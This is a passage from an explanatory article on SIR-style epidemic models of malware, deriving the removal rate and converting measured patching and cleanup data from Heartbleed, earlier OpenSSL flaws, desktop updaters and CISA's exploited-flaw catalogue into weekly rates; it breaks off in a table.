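# Measured rates of patching, cleanup and takedown, and the removal term in models of malware and self-copying AI

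## What the removal rate is and why spread depends on it

Malware is harmful software that runs on a computer without the owner's consent. Some malware copies itself, including viruses, which attach their code to programs or disks and travel with them, and worms, which travel over a network on their own by breaking into machines that share a flaw. Since the early 1990s researchers have described the spread of both with equations from the study of infectious disease. The transmission rate in these equations is the rate at which an infected machine infects others. The removal rate is the rate at which infected machines stop infecting others because somebody cleans them, disconnects them or throws them away. Whether an outbreak grows or dies out depends on the balance between the two.

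In these models, a "host" is anything malware can run on, such as a machine, an account or a website. A vulnerable host has the flaw but does not yet carry the malware. An infected host carries the malware and can pass it on. A removed host no longer spreads the malware and cannot catch it again. Epidemiologists call a model with these three states an SIR model, for susceptible, infected and removed, and trace it to a 1927 paper by Kermack and McKendrick. In the related SIS model, a cleaned host immediately becomes vulnerable again.

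### The SIR equations and the threshold

Let s, i and r stand for the shares of all hosts that are vulnerable, infected and removed, so that s + i + r = 1. Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues (2014), in *Epidemic processes in complex networks*, a long review of the field, give equations equivalent to these, with the letter μ for the removal rate γ:

ds/dt = −βsi

di/dt = βsi − γi

dr/dt = γi

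The term βsi is the flow of new infections. The transmission rate β is the number of hosts that one infected host infects per unit of time while every other host is still vulnerable. When only a share s is vulnerable, that number drops to βs. The term γi is the flow of removals, and γ is the chance per unit of time that an infected host stops being infectious for any reason.

Rearranging the middle equation gives di/dt = (βs − γ)i, so infections rise as long as βs is larger than γ. At the start of an outbreak nearly every host is vulnerable, so s is close to 1 and the infected share is approximately i(0)e^((β−γ)t). This share grows exponentially if β is larger than γ and declines exponentially if β is smaller.

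The reproduction number R0 expresses the same condition per host. An infected host stays infectious for an average time of 1/γ and causes β infections per unit of time in a fully vulnerable population, so it infects R0 = β/γ others. Growth in such a population requires R0 > 1. Once some hosts are no longer vulnerable, growth requires s > 1/R0, where s is the fraction still vulnerable. With an R0 of 4, growth stops once three quarters of the hosts are no longer vulnerable.

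Even when R0 is above 1, an infection can die out by chance while only a few hosts carry it, as Pastor-Satorras and colleagues point out. If the rates are constant, a lone infected host is either removed before it infects another, with probability γ/(β+γ), or infects another first, with probability β/(β+γ). In the second case, extinction requires two independent lines of infection to die out. The probability of extinction, q, therefore satisfies q = γ/(β+γ) + q²β/(β+γ). When β is larger than γ, the relevant solution is q = γ/β, so at an R0 of 2, half of all introductions by a single infected host die out.

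The equations also assume that any host is equally likely to contact any other, which is a fair approximation for a worm that picks internet addresses at random but a poor one for a virus passed between colleagues on floppy disks.

### Kephart and White's computer viruses

Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White, at IBM's High Integrity Computing Laboratory, were dealing with viruses that spread by floppy disk. Serazzi and Zanero, in *Computer Virus Propagation Models*, describe their 1991 paper as the first complete application of mathematical models to the spread of computer viruses. The paper put a susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model on a directed graph, where each point is a computer and each arrow is a route by which programs pass from one computer to another. When the arrows were sparser, infections spread more slowly and more often failed to take off.

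*Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) later described the model using two daily probabilities for each infected system. The birth rate of the virus, β, is the probability that the system has an infectious contact with another system, and the death rate, γ, is the probability that somebody discovers the infection and cleans it up. In a simulation of 100 machines with a birth rate five times the death rate, the number of infected machines rose and then levelled off. With a birth rate 10% below the death rate, the virus reached a few machines and died out.

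IBM also collected data, recording every virus incident in a stable population of PCs that numbered several hundred thousand by 1995. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (Kephart and White, 1993) reported that only a small fraction of known viruses had ever appeared in a real incident, partly because many were below the epidemic threshold. *Computers and epidemiology* (Kephart, White and Chess, 1993) added that even the successful viruses spread much more slowly than the exponential rate some people had claimed.

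The incident records also give a rough picture of spread below the threshold. Kephart and White, in *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?*, define an incident as everything that follows from one entry of a virus into an organisation. The average incident reached 3.4 PCs while the monitored firms were still introducing anti-virus software, user education and central reporting, and 1.6 PCs in 1991, when those measures had been in place for some time. Kephart and White concluded that the firms were below the threshold and could not sustain an infection on their own.

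Suppose each incident started with one infected PC, and each infected PC infected R others on average. The expected size is then 1 + R + R² + …, or 1/(1 − R), which gives an R of about 0.71 in the earlier period and 0.38 in the later one. If transmission stayed the same, removal became nearly twice as fast. This calculation is crude because the averages include incidents of size zero, where staff caught the virus on an incoming diskette, and because the new policies may have reduced transmission as well as speeding up removal.

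News coverage of the Michelangelo virus in 1992 raised the removal rate for every PC virus in circulation for about two weeks. Michelangelo overwrote part of the hard disk of any infected PC started up on 6 March, and in the weeks before that date the coverage led many people to buy anti-virus software. White and colleagues found that incident reports rose to unprecedented levels in the two weeks before 6 March, then fell below their earlier level for a few months. Reports rose because people were finding infections that had sat unnoticed for days or weeks, not because the viruses were spreading faster. Most of the infections they found were other viruses. Stoned, the most common virus at the time, turned up about three times as often as Michelangelo.

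### From survival curves to rates

Observers infer the removal rate from a survival curve, which shows the share of an initial group of hosts that is still infected (or still vulnerable, or still online) after a given time. The hazard is the removal rate among the hosts that remain at a given age of the infection. If 100 hosts are still infected at the start of a day and two are removed that day, the hazard is about 0.02 per day, regardless of how many hosts were in the initial group.

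In the simplest models the hazard is constant. A host infected for a year is then exactly as likely to leave tomorrow as a host infected an hour ago, and the survival curve is the exponential e^(−γt). Everything else follows from that formula:

- The half-life, the time by which half the hosts have gone, is ln 2/γ, or 0.693/γ.
- The mean lifetime is the area under the survival curve, 1/γ, which makes it 1.44 times the half-life.
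- A single point on the curve is enough to find the rate. If a share p remains after time t, then γ = −ln(p)/t. A group with 40% still infected after ten weeks has a γ of 0.092 per week and a mean lifetime of about 11 weeks.

A half-life of 30 days corresponds to a removal rate of 0.693/30 = 0.023 per day, or 0.16 per week, and a mean lifetime of 43 days. The mean is longer than the half-life because some hosts stay infected for many months. To sustain an outbreak at this removal rate, each infected host has to infect, on average, one other host every 43 days.

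Suppose infections have a half-life of 30 days and each causes an average of two new ones before it is removed. Then β is 0.32 per week, R0 is 2 and infections double about every 30 days. If defenders cut the half-life to 15 days, growth stops. If the half-life instead lengthens to 60 days, R0 rises to 4 and the doubling time falls to about 20 days, even though the malware has not changed.

| Half-life | Removal rate per week | Mean lifetime | Still infected after four weeks |
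|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4.9 | 1.4 days | practically none |
| 7 days | 0.69 | 10 days | 6% |
| 30 days | 0.16 | 43 days | 52% |
| 180 days | 0.027 | 260 days | 90% |
| 365 days | 0.013 | 1.4 years | 95% |

At a rate of 0.16 per week, 15% of hosts leave in a week. The share is 1 − e^(−0.16), slightly below 16%, because the rate applies only to the hosts that remain, and their number shrinks during the week. This difference hardly matters for small rates but grows with the rate, so a rate can be as high as 4.9 per week even though the share that leaves can't exceed 100%.

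Models assume a constant hazard for convenience. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues note that for many human diseases the infectious period clusters around a typical length, which an exponential curve does not reproduce. In malware data, the hazard usually falls as the infection ages, which also doesn't fit an exponential. The formula for R0 still holds in both cases if 1/γ is replaced by the actual mean lifetime of an infection, because a host that infects others at a steady rate causes infections in proportion to the time it stays infectious. The half-life can't replace the mean in this formula, because two groups of hosts can have the same half-life and very different mean lifetimes.

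### Four processes in one number

The letter γ covers several processes with different people behind them.

Patching repairs a flaw so that malware can no longer infect the host through it. Cleanup removes the malware from an infected host but may leave the flaw in place. In a takedown, a hosting provider, domain registrar or public authority disables a malicious site, server, domain or account. Retirement happens when the owner unplugs the device, replaces it or lets it break, perhaps without learning that it was infected.

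The Code Red worm shows why patching and cleanup need separate names. Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002) report in *Code-Red* that it infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours on 19 July 2001. The worm existed only in a machine's memory, as Serazzi and Zanero explain, so a restart removed it. Without a patch to close the hole permanently, the cleaned server returned to the vulnerable pool and could be infected again.

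Patching also acts on hosts that the malware has not reached. In *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002) object that the standard SIR model removes only infected hosts from circulation, while real countermeasures also remove vulnerable ones. If owners patch vulnerable hosts at a rate ν, an extra term makes the first equation ds/dt = −βsi − νs. While infections are rare, the vulnerable share falls as e^(−νt), and growth ends when it reaches 1/R0, after a time of ln(R0)/ν. With R0 at 2 and a patching half-life of 30 days, growth ends after 30 days even if nobody cleans infected hosts any faster.

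The damage done in those 30 days depends on how fast the malware spreads. If γ is 0.16 per week and β is 0.32, infections grow by about a third before they start to fall. If γ is 7 per week and β is 14, R0 is the same, but the formula gives growth of more than 500,000-fold. In practice, the worm would run out of vulnerable hosts long before the patches arrived. Patching that takes months can stop slow malware, but patches against a fast worm have to be installed before it starts spreading.

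When several processes act on the same infected host independently, their rates add. Over a short time dt the host escapes cleanup with probability 1 − γ1dt and takedown with probability 1 − γ2dt. It escapes both with the product of the two, which is 1 − (γ1 + γ2)dt once dt is small enough to ignore its square. The same holds for any number of processes:

γ = γ1 + γ2 + γ3 + …

In an invented example, cleanup alone would take 10 days on average, takedown 50 days and retirement four years. The rates are 0.70, 0.14 and 0.005 per week, which add up to about 0.84 per week. The mean lifetime is therefore 8.3 days, shorter than any of the processes would give alone. Cleanup accounts for 83% of removals. Doubling the cleanup rate cuts the mean lifetime to 4.5 days, while doubling the retirement rate cuts it by only about an hour. The fastest process has the most effect on the mean lifetime, and errors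 in the slow rates hardly matter as long as a fast process is at work.

Removal rates can be added only when the processes act on the same host. If half of all hosts have an attentive administrator and the other half have none, the sum of the administrators' rate and the retirement rate describes only the first half. Hosts in the second half are removed at the retirement rate alone, and the survival curve for the whole population is the average of the two halves' curves. The processes may also not be independent, since an owner who never patches probably doesn't run a virus scanner either.

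Records also often mix these processes. In the Code Red data that Zou and colleagues use, a host counts as deactivated once it stops sending unsolicited traffic. Its owner may have patched or restarted it, or a network operator may have filtered its traffic while the worm kept running. The cause doesn't change the total γ for that day, but it matters a great deal for predicting whether the host will come back.

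### Why modellers so often assume γ

Halving the transmission rate β has the same effect on R0 = β/γ as doubling the removal rate γ, but the two changes do not have equal effects at every moment of an outbreak. Fits to the Code Red data put transmission at about 1.8 new infections per infected host per hour, or roughly 300 per week. At that transmission rate, a removal rate of 0.16 per week would have no visible effect on the first day, so Staniford, Paxson and Weaver reasonably left removal out of their early model of the worm.

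Even so, the omission made their model less accurate. It implied that the worm had infected almost every vulnerable server online by 19:00 UTC. Zou and colleagues, who allowed for countermeasures and for the congestion that slowed the worm, estimated about 60%. Their model also accounts for the fall in scanning during the last hours of the day, which the earlier model could not explain. Because they added both factors together, their result does not show how much of the difference between the two estimates was due to removal.

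Another reason for assuming a value for γ is the way modellers obtain their numbers. Serazzi and Zanero remark that modellers could calculate the probabilities from the details of the infection mechanism but are more likely to fit them to data on actual outbreaks. However, data from the early part of an outbreak determine only the difference β − γ. Growth of 0.16 per week fits a β of 0.32 with a γ of 0.16 as well as it fits a β of 1.16 with a γ of 1.00. A 20% cut in transmission would leave the first outbreak growing, because its R0 is 2, but would end the second, whose R0 is 1.16. Fitting the early curve cannot distinguish the two cases, so the modeller has to take γ from another source or choose a value.

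The removal rate can be estimated from measurements of patching and cleanup. Anyone who can test the same servers for a flaw every week can draw a survival curve for patching, and anyone who can see infected machines calling their controller can record when the calls stop. Transmission is much harder to measure because observers can rarely establish which host infected which. It also depends heavily on the design of the particular malware, whereas removal depends largely on the habits of the people who look after the hosts, which may carry over from one outbreak to the next. Those habits can also change quickly, however. The same PC owners removed viruses far faster in the two weeks before 6 March 1992 than in the months before and after.

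## How fast internet servers are patched after a flaw is disclosed

On 7 April 2014 the OpenSSL project announced a flaw in its encryption library, known as Heartbleed, and released a corrected version. A large share of the world's web servers used the library. An attacker could send a malformed request to make a vulnerable server return part of its memory, which might hold passwords or the server's private encryption key. Anyone could test a server for the flaw remotely, so several teams scanned the internet repeatedly over the following weeks and counted the servers that still had it.

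Their counts give the patching rate ν of vulnerable hosts, not the removal rate γ of infected ones.

### The first two days of Heartbleed

In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues tracked the Alexa Top 1 Million, a ranking of the most visited websites, and a random 1% sample of all public internet addresses, redrawn every eight hours. Their scanner sent a harmless version of the malformed request, which only unpatched servers answered. When a test timed out, the scanner wrongly recorded the server as safe, which the team estimated happened for 6.5% to 10.5% of hosts.

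The researchers began scanning 48 hours after the announcement and missed the fastest patching, so they used the software that sites were running to estimate how many had been vulnerable at first. They put the initial share at 24% to 55% of the HTTPS sites (sites that offer encrypted connections) in the top million. Two days later it was 11.5%. Between half and four fifths of the vulnerable sites had patched by then, a patching rate of 2.6 to 5.5 per week, or a mean lifetime of 1.3 to 2.7 days.

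The biggest sites patched faster still. At least 44 of the top 100 had been vulnerable, and only five remained so 22 hours after the announcement. Within 48 hours, every site in the top 500 had patched. The drop from 44 to five implies a patching rate of about 17 per week, or a mean lifetime of ten hours. This rate is somewhat too high because a Google employee had found the flaw in March, and Google repaired its own servers before the public announcement.

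### The slowdown in the following weeks

Between 9 April and 4 June, the vulnerable share fell from 11.5% to 3.1% in the top million and from 6.0% to 1.9% among all HTTPS hosts. The average rates of decline over those eight weeks were 0.16 and 0.14 per week, which correspond to mean lifetimes of six and seven weeks.

The weekly patching rate was rarely close to that average. Of the hosts that were vulnerable on 9 April, 73% had patched by a month after the announcement, a rate of 0.33 per week and a mean lifetime of three weeks for a vulnerable host. If the other 27% is applied to the starting share of 11.5%, 3.1% of the top million were still vulnerable after that month. The share was still 3.1% on 4 June, so almost no patching happened in the second month.

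A comparison of two full scans, on 24 April and 1 May, gives an even lower figure. Of the servers that were vulnerable on 24 April and presented the same security certificate on 1 May, 0.36% had patched. At that rate, 0.0036 per week, servers would stay vulnerable for more than five years on average. The true rate was probably higher, since the comparison leaves out operators who patched and changed their certificate in the same week.

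*Heartbleed* (meatwad and bl4ckt0ts, 2014), by two pseudonymous researchers at the company Kudelski Security, recorded the start of the slowdown. They scanned the entire public internet on four consecutive days and found 1,762,470 vulnerable HTTPS hosts on 10 April and 1,465,879 on 13 April. The rate averaged 0.43 per week over the three days, which corresponds to a mean lifetime of 16 days, but it fell each day, from 0.68 per week to 0.44 and then to 0.17. Part of this drop may be a weekend effect, because 12 and 13 April were a Saturday and a Sunday.

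The smoothness of these curves is also a little misleading, because what looks like a few hundred thousand separate decisions to patch was sometimes three or four. Ten networks, nearly all run by hosting or cloud companies, held more than half of the vulnerable hosts on 9 April, but only 9% of all HTTPS hosts. When several of these companies patched in bulk on 22 and 23 April, the vulnerable share fell from 4.6% to 2.6% in 24 hours. A model that gives every host an independent chance of being patched would not produce such a sudden drop.

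### Errata Security's monthly counts

The most widely quoted figures came from Robert Graham, the head of Errata Security, who scanned the internet three times, about a month apart. Constantin (2014), writing for the IDG News Service, reported that Graham found 615,268 vulnerable servers in the days after the announcement and 318,239 a month later. In June he counted 309,197, so operators had fixed only about 9,000 more.

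The patching rate was ln(615,268/318,239), or 0.66 per month, in the first month and ln(318,239/309,197), or 0.029 per month, in the second, a drop by a factor of 23. In weekly terms, the rate fell from 0.15 to 0.0066, and the implied mean lifetime of an unpatched server rose from under seven weeks to almost three years.

The size of this drop is less certain than it appears, because Graham's totals did not distinguish servers he couldn't reach from servers that had been patched. According to Help Net Security's *A month after Heartbleed, many servers are still vulnerable*, his May scan also found about 6 million fewer servers that supported encryption at all. He suspected that networks had recognised his scan as an attack and blocked it, or that some replies had been lost because of congestion at his internet provider.

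The effect can be estimated roughly from Kudelski's scans, which found about 29 million HTTPS hosts. If Graham's April scan reached as many, the May scan missed about a fifth of them, and the vulnerable total in May should have been nearer 400,000. The first month's rate then falls to 0.10 per week. If the June scan ran into the same obstacles as the May scan, the slowdown is about 15-fold instead of 23-fold. The slowdown itself is not in doubt, since Durumeric and colleagues found it with a different scanner.

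Graham's totals are also much lower than everyone else's. Kudelski's count for 10 April is nearly three times Graham's first count. It amounts to 6.0% of the HTTPS hosts that answered, the same share that Durumeric and colleagues found a day earlier, so Graham's count is the outlier. His scan most likely missed many vulnerable servers because of timeouts and blocking. This is an inference from the size of the gap, although both problems are known to have affected scans that month. If a scan misses the same fraction of servers every time, the error cancels out when one count is divided by the next, and the rate is still correct. A change in the fraction missed, such as the one in May, distorts the rate.

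Some servers became vulnerable after the announcement, which net counts don't show. Yngve Pettersen, a developer at Opera Software, regularly tested about 500,000 servers. In his May scan, 20% of the vulnerable ones had passed an earlier test. He suspected that some administrators, under pressure to do something, had upgraded old but safe software to a newer version that still contained the flaw. His data were imperfect, since some servers had changed address between scans and he later withdrew his results for one make of equipment because of a measurement error. If the effect was real, patching was somewhat faster than the falling totals indicate, because newly vulnerable servers were replacing some of the repaired ones.

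### Patched servers with compromised keys

Patching a server against Heartbleed was not enough, because an attacker who had already copied its private key could still impersonate the site. To prevent this, the operator also had to create a new key, obtain a new certificate (the signed file that ties a site's name to its key) and revoke the old one.

*Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, by Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, measured patching, certificate replacement and revocation among the top million sites. The researchers inferred which servers had once been vulnerable from other features of their encryption software. This method identified 98% of the hosts that an earlier scan had found vulnerable. By 30 April, 23 days after Heartbleed was announced, about 10% of the affected certificates were still on unpatched servers, but 73% had not been replaced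 and 87% had not been revoked.

The corresponding rates are 0.71 per week for patching (a mean lifetime of 10 days), 0.095 per week for replacement (11 weeks) and 0.042 per week for revocation (24 weeks). A model of the recovery from Heartbleed that used only the patching rate would have overstated how fast stolen keys became useless by a factor of about 17.

Durumeric and colleagues found that only 10% of the sites still vulnerable after two days replaced their certificates within a month, and 14% of those kept the same private key, so the new certificate gave no protection. This figure is lower than the 27% of Zhang and colleagues, probably because it leaves out sites that patched in the first 48 hours, whose operators were the most likely to replace their certificates.

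The choice of starting date affects the patching figures in the same way. Zhang and colleagues found 10% of servers unpatched after three weeks, while the other study found 27% unpatched after a month. These results are compatible if 24% to 55% of sites were vulnerable at the outset, because the 3.1% of sites that never patched would then be between 6% and 13% of the original group, a range that includes 10%.

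### Two earlier flaws

Patching had followed a similar course twelve years earlier. On 30 July 2002 the OpenSSL project disclosed a flaw that let an attacker take over a web server completely. Rescorla (2003), in *Security holes... Who cares?*, followed 891 servers, which he had found through a search engine, and tested them at least twice a day. He fitted the percentage still vulnerable after t days with the curve

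V(t) = 36e^(−0.11t) + 60

In the curve, 36 is the percentage of servers whose administrators were patching, and 60 is the percentage that were not being patched. (The two add up to 96 instead of 100 because the curve doesn't fully capture the first day, when 16% of administrators installed a fix.) The first group was patched at a rate of 0.11 per day, or 0.77 per week, which gives a vulnerable server a mean lifetime of nine days. Across all the servers, 60% were still vulnerable after 27 days, which works out to an average patching rate of 0.13 per week and a mean lifetime of nearly eight weeks.

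In mid-September a worm called Slapper began breaking into servers through this flaw. A new wave of patching followed, which levelled off with about a third of the servers still vulnerable. Most of the administrators who patched in September must have had the chance to patch in August, since the same channels had carried the original warning. Rescorla thought many of them had been waiting, deliberately or not, until somebody was exploiting the flaw.

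A flaw in Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, produced a different curve. From 2006 until May 2008, its copy of OpenSSL generated keys so predictable that an attacker could list all of them in advance. As with Heartbleed, administrators had to replace the keys as well as patch the software. For *When Private Keys are Public*, Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues (2009) spent 173 days checking, almost daily, about 59,000 servers that people at the University of California, San Diego had visited. They found weak keys on 751 servers, 30% of which were still vulnerable at the end.

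The average rate is 0.049 per week, with a mean lifetime of 21 weeks. The share of servers with weak certificates fell gradually over the whole six months, rather than dropping quickly and then levelling off. Yilek and colleagues attribute this partly to certificates expiring. A certificate typically lasts a year or two, and a patched server would generate a sound key at the next renewal even if its administrator had never heard of the problem. During the study, 34% of all servers changed their certificates, weak or not, which comes to 0.017 per week. Routine renewal could therefore account for about a third of the observed rate. The scans began four days after the disclosure, so they may also have missed the early phase.

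| Population and period | Share unpatched at the end | Rate per week | Mean lifetime at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed, top million sites, first two days (Durumeric and colleagues) | 21–48% | 2.6–5.5 | 1.3–2.7 days |
| Heartbleed, top million sites, first 23 days (Zhang and colleagues) | 10% | 0.71 | 10 days |
| Heartbleed, all HTTPS hosts, 10–13 April (meatwad and bl4ckt0ts) | 83% | 0.43 | 16 days |
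| Heartbleed, all HTTPS hosts, 9 April–4 June (Durumeric and colleagues) | 32% | 0.14 | 7 weeks |
| Heartbleed, Errata counts, first month (Constantin) | 52% | 0.15 | 6.6 weeks |
| Heartbleed, Errata counts, second month (Constantin) | 97% | 0.0066 | 2.9 years |
| OpenSSL flaw of 2002, first 27 days (Rescorla) | 60% | 0.13 | 7.6 weeks |
| Debian keys, 173 days (Yilek and colleagues) | 30% | 0.049 | 21 weeks |

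Each percentage refers to the hosts that were vulnerable at the start of the period in that row.

### Why the curve flattens

Under the curve fitted to the 2002 data, the average patching rate drops from 0.29 per week on the first day to 0.02 after four weeks. This can happen without any administrator becoming slower, because the attentive ones patch first and the others run a growing share of the servers still unpatched.

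Rescorla distinguished three groups of administrators, roughly equal in size: those who patch when they hear of a flaw, those who patch when somebody starts to exploit it, and those who never patch. Donelan (2004), replying on a network operators' mailing list to a post about Rescorla's paper, called the same pattern his "40/40 rule", with about 40% patching before an exploit appears and about 40% afterwards. He gave no data of his own, so the rule is an experienced person's impression and not a second measurement.

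In the 2002 data, how well a server had been kept up to date was a good predictor of which group it belonged to. Of the servers running the latest version of OpenSSL when the flaw was disclosed, 70% had a fix after four weeks, or 0.30 per week. The share was 30% to 40% for slightly older versions, or about 0.11 per week, and under 10% for most of the versions before those, or less than 0.03 per week. Patching also varied by host, with 71% of the servers in the smallest address blocks still vulnerable, against 15% of those at the largest hosting company in the sample.

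Durumeric and colleagues found 588,686 hosts still vulnerable to Heartbleed on 24 April, and 56% of them were embedded devices such as printers, firewalls and network storage units rather than conventional servers. Many owners of these devices probably had no patch to install. Emails to the operators of the other hosts did speed up patching.

The number of servers left unpatched also falls over several years, though not necessarily through patching. CERT.at's *Heartbleed* (2017), an analysis by Austria's computer emergency response team, found the flaw in about 0.22% of the encrypted web and mail servers behind Austrian domain names in January 2017. If these servers had started from the worldwide 1.9% of June 2014, the removal rate would be 0.016 per week and the mean lifetime 64 weeks. Some of that decline came from domains moving to other servers or disappearing. Of the 1,557 web domains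 still affected, 809 were on one machine that a local provider used for domains not in use, and another 480 were on a machine that served only for-sale notices. There was little reason to maintain either machine. Heninger's *Random number generation done wrong* (2017) cites a 2013 count of 31,111 hosts that still used the Debian keys for remote login, five years after the disclosure.

The patching curves date from 2002 to 2014. Automatic updates and professional hosting may have increased the share of servers that are patched quickly since then. Automatic updates already played a role in the response to Heartbleed, when several operating-system vendors sent out a patch that most machines would install without any action by the owner.

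### What the unpatched remainder means for a worm

Errata's counts show 52% of the original pool still unpatched after a month. A worm can grow when the unpatched share is above 1/R0, so any worm with an R0 above about 1.9 could have grown in that pool. Zhang and colleagues found 10% for popular sites, and at that share the worm would have needed an R0 above 10. The threshold for all hosts is more relevant to a worm that picks addresses at random, because it can reach the whole internet and not just the well-run part.

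Heartbleed could not have spread a worm on its own, because it let attackers read a server's memory but not run programs there. The calculation applies to a flaw that does let attackers run programs and that administrators patch at the same pace as Heartbleed.

Suppose a worm with an R0 of 3 had used such a flaw. In the standard SIR model, it would eventually infect 94% of the hosts if nobody had patched. If it started a month after the disclosure, with 52% still vulnerable and no further patching, it would infect 32% of the original pool. Patching about half of the hosts would not prevent the outbreak, but it would prevent about two thirds of the infections, because patched hosts also don't pass the worm on.

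A plateau in patching also makes it harder to forecast when a worm will stop growing. A worm with an R0 of 3 stops growing once the vulnerable share falls to one third. If patching had continued at the rate Errata measured in the first month, that would have happened about seven weeks after the disclosure. If patching instead slows to the second month's rate, it takes about 16 months. A modeller who had only the April and May counts could easily have forecast the earlier date.

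Slapper is the closest real case to this example. When it appeared, almost 60% of the servers in Rescorla's sample were vulnerable, so the worm needed an R0 of only about 1.7 to grow. Patching then cut the vulnerable share to a third, which raised the threshold to 3. These figures are approximate for Slapper because it attacked only Linux machines, and the sample also included servers on other systems.

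The level at which patching plateaus makes little difference to whether the fastest worms spread. Dividing Code Red's early transmission rate of roughly 300 per week by a removal rate of 0.16 per week gives an R0 of nearly 1,900, so such a worm would still grow even if administrators had patched 999 of every 1,000 vulnerable hosts.

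## How fast personal computers and company networks are patched

Web server administrators mostly patch by hand after they hear of a flaw. On a personal computer, an updater supplied by the software's maker does most of the patching. This small program periodically contacts the maker's server, downloads any new version, and either installs it silently or asks the user for permission. The delay depends on how often the computer is switched on, whether the user agrees, and whether the updater runs even if nobody opens the program it updates.

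In a company, the IT department usually handles patching. Staff test a patch, approve it and install it centrally, often in an agreed maintenance window when a short outage does the least harm. Much of this work follows a calendar because Microsoft releases most of its patches on one fixed day a month. News coverage therefore affects the pace of patching less than it did for Heartbleed, and the curves lack the surge seen in the first two days after Heartbleed was disclosed.

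Researchers can't scan for most of these flaws over the internet, because a browser or a document reader does not answer requests from outside. The data have to come from software on the machines themselves, usually those of a security company's customers.

### Ten programs on 8.4 million computers

*The Attack of the Clones* (2015), by Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, followed 8.4 million Windows computers between 2008 and 2012. The owners had installed Symantec's consumer anti-virus software and agreed to share data, including a record of each new program file on the machine. The researchers used the file versions to work out when each computer received vulnerable and patched versions of ten popular programs. They grouped 1,593 flaws into 408 clusters, each fixed by a single update. If a computer left the study unpatched, they counted it only up to the date it left.

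More than half of the computers were in the United States, and owners who install anti-virus software may patch sooner than others, which would make patching look faster than it is. However, the data did not show when somebody deleted a vulnerable program, so that computer was still counted as vulnerable, which made patching look slower.

The median time to patch half of the vulnerable computers was 45 days. If the patching rate were constant, it would be 0.11 per week, and a computer would stay unpatched for about nine weeks on average. But the median covers only the 78% of clusters that reached the halfway mark before the study ended. Only 54% of all clusters reached it within 100 days, so the median for all clusters is nearer three months, and the rate is about half as high.

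The differences between programs were large:

| Program | Days until half were patched | Rate per week | Mean lifetime at that rate | Clusters that reached 90% patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 15 | 0.32 | 3 weeks | 93% |
| Firefox | 36 | 0.13 | 7 weeks | 39% |
| Word | 79 | 0.061 | 16 weeks | 50% |
| Safari | 123 | 0.039 | 25 weeks | 23% |
| Adobe Reader | 188 | 0.026 | 39 weeks | 13% |
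| Flash Player | 247 | 0.020 | 51 weeks | 5% |

Chrome had updated itself automatically since its first version, but its patching still slowed over time. Patches took 246 days to reach 90% of computers and 447 days to reach 95%. The patching rate was therefore 0.32 per week until half of computers were patched, about 0.05 from there to 90%, and about 0.02 after that.

An earlier study of Google's web logs, which Nappa and colleagues cite, found that 97% of active copies of Chrome had the new version within 21 days. That is a patching rate of 1.2 per week, or a mean of six days before a copy is updated. The logs covered only browsers in use, whereas the Symantec data included unopened copies on the disk. The Chrome rate suits malware that infects people as they browse. The slower Symantec rate applies if an attacker can get the computer to open an unused copy, which Nappa and colleagues showed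 is sometimes possible.

Another study they cite found that Windows itself was patched even faster. After Microsoft released a patch, 80% of Windows Update users received it within 24 hours, which corresponds to a rate of 11 per week and a mean lifetime of 15 hours. This conversion assumes that the first day's pace continued and that receiving a patch is the same as installing it. Update logs like these also leave out computers whose owners or administrators have turned off automatic updates, which is common in companies.

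### The effect of automatic updating

The fairest test of automatic updating compares versions of the same program. Firefox, Flash Player and Adobe Reader all introduced silent updates during the study. With silent updates, the time to patch half of the vulnerable computers fell from 26 days to 20 for Firefox, from 158 to 107 for Flash Player, and from 97 to 62 for Adobe Reader. Across all ten programs, it was 27 days for versions with silent updates and 41 days for versions that needed the user's help, equivalent to patching rates of 0.18 and 0.12 per week.

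A gain of about 50% is smaller than one would expect from the gap between Chrome and Flash Player, and even this gain is uncertain. Firefox and Flash Player introduced silent updates only in 2012, the last year of data, so slow clusters had little time to reach the halfway mark and be counted in the median. People who already had the newest version also probably updated promptly in general. Both figures for Adobe Reader are well below the 188 days for all users, which could not happen if the two groups together made up the whole sample. The ratio between the two figures is probably more reliable than either figure alone.

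Who used the computer mattered about as much. Nappa and colleagues identified software developers and security analysts by the specialist programs on their machines. Security analysts took 18 days to patch half of their vulnerable programs, developers took 24, and users in general took 45. The analysts' rate of 0.27 per week is roughly what well-informed users managed with the same updaters, though the study identified only 369 analysts.

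### One flaw in two programs

Programs often share code, so two programs on the same computer can have the same flaw. Nappa and colleagues found 80 such flaws, most of them in Firefox and the email program Thunderbird. The two programs' patches for the same flaw came out a median of 11 days apart, and in one case 118 days apart.

A flaw disclosed in April 2011 affected both Flash Player and Adobe Reader, which contained its own copy of the Flash code. Patching began three days after disclosure for Flash Player and nine days after for Reader. It took 152 days for half of the Reader installations to be patched, and fewer than half of the Flash Player installations were patched by the end of the study. As with the Slapper worm, a second wave of patching followed a surge of attacks in May, when 86% of the Flash Player installations were still vulnerable.

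The rates of two such patches can't simply be added, because the host stays vulnerable until the later one arrives. If the patches arrive independently at constant rates a and b, the mean time until both are in place is

1/a + 1/b − 1/(a + b)

Chrome and Safari shared the code that displays web pages, so a computer with both browsers stayed vulnerable to a flaw in that code until both were patched. At the rates in the table, this would take about 26 weeks on average, against 25 weeks with Safari alone, so Chrome's fast updates would hardly have protected the computer. The 26-week estimate assumes that the two delays are independent. They are not really, because careful owners may patch both browsers quickly, but the average can't fall below Safari's 25 weeks.

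### Known exploited flaws in companies

The fullest recent data on company patching concern flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA adds a flaw when it has evidence that attackers are using it. In February 2026 the catalogue held 1,517 flaws, about one in 200 of all those ever published.

In *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026), Qualys, a company that sells vulnerability scanning, tracked these flaws at more than 10,000 organisations. Each record is one flaw on one machine, and time is counted from the day CISA lists the flaw. In the 2025 data, 86% of 527 million records were still open at the end of that first day.

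| Days since CISA listed the flaw | Share still open at the end | Rate per week | Mean lifetime at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 68% | 0.23 | 4 weeks |
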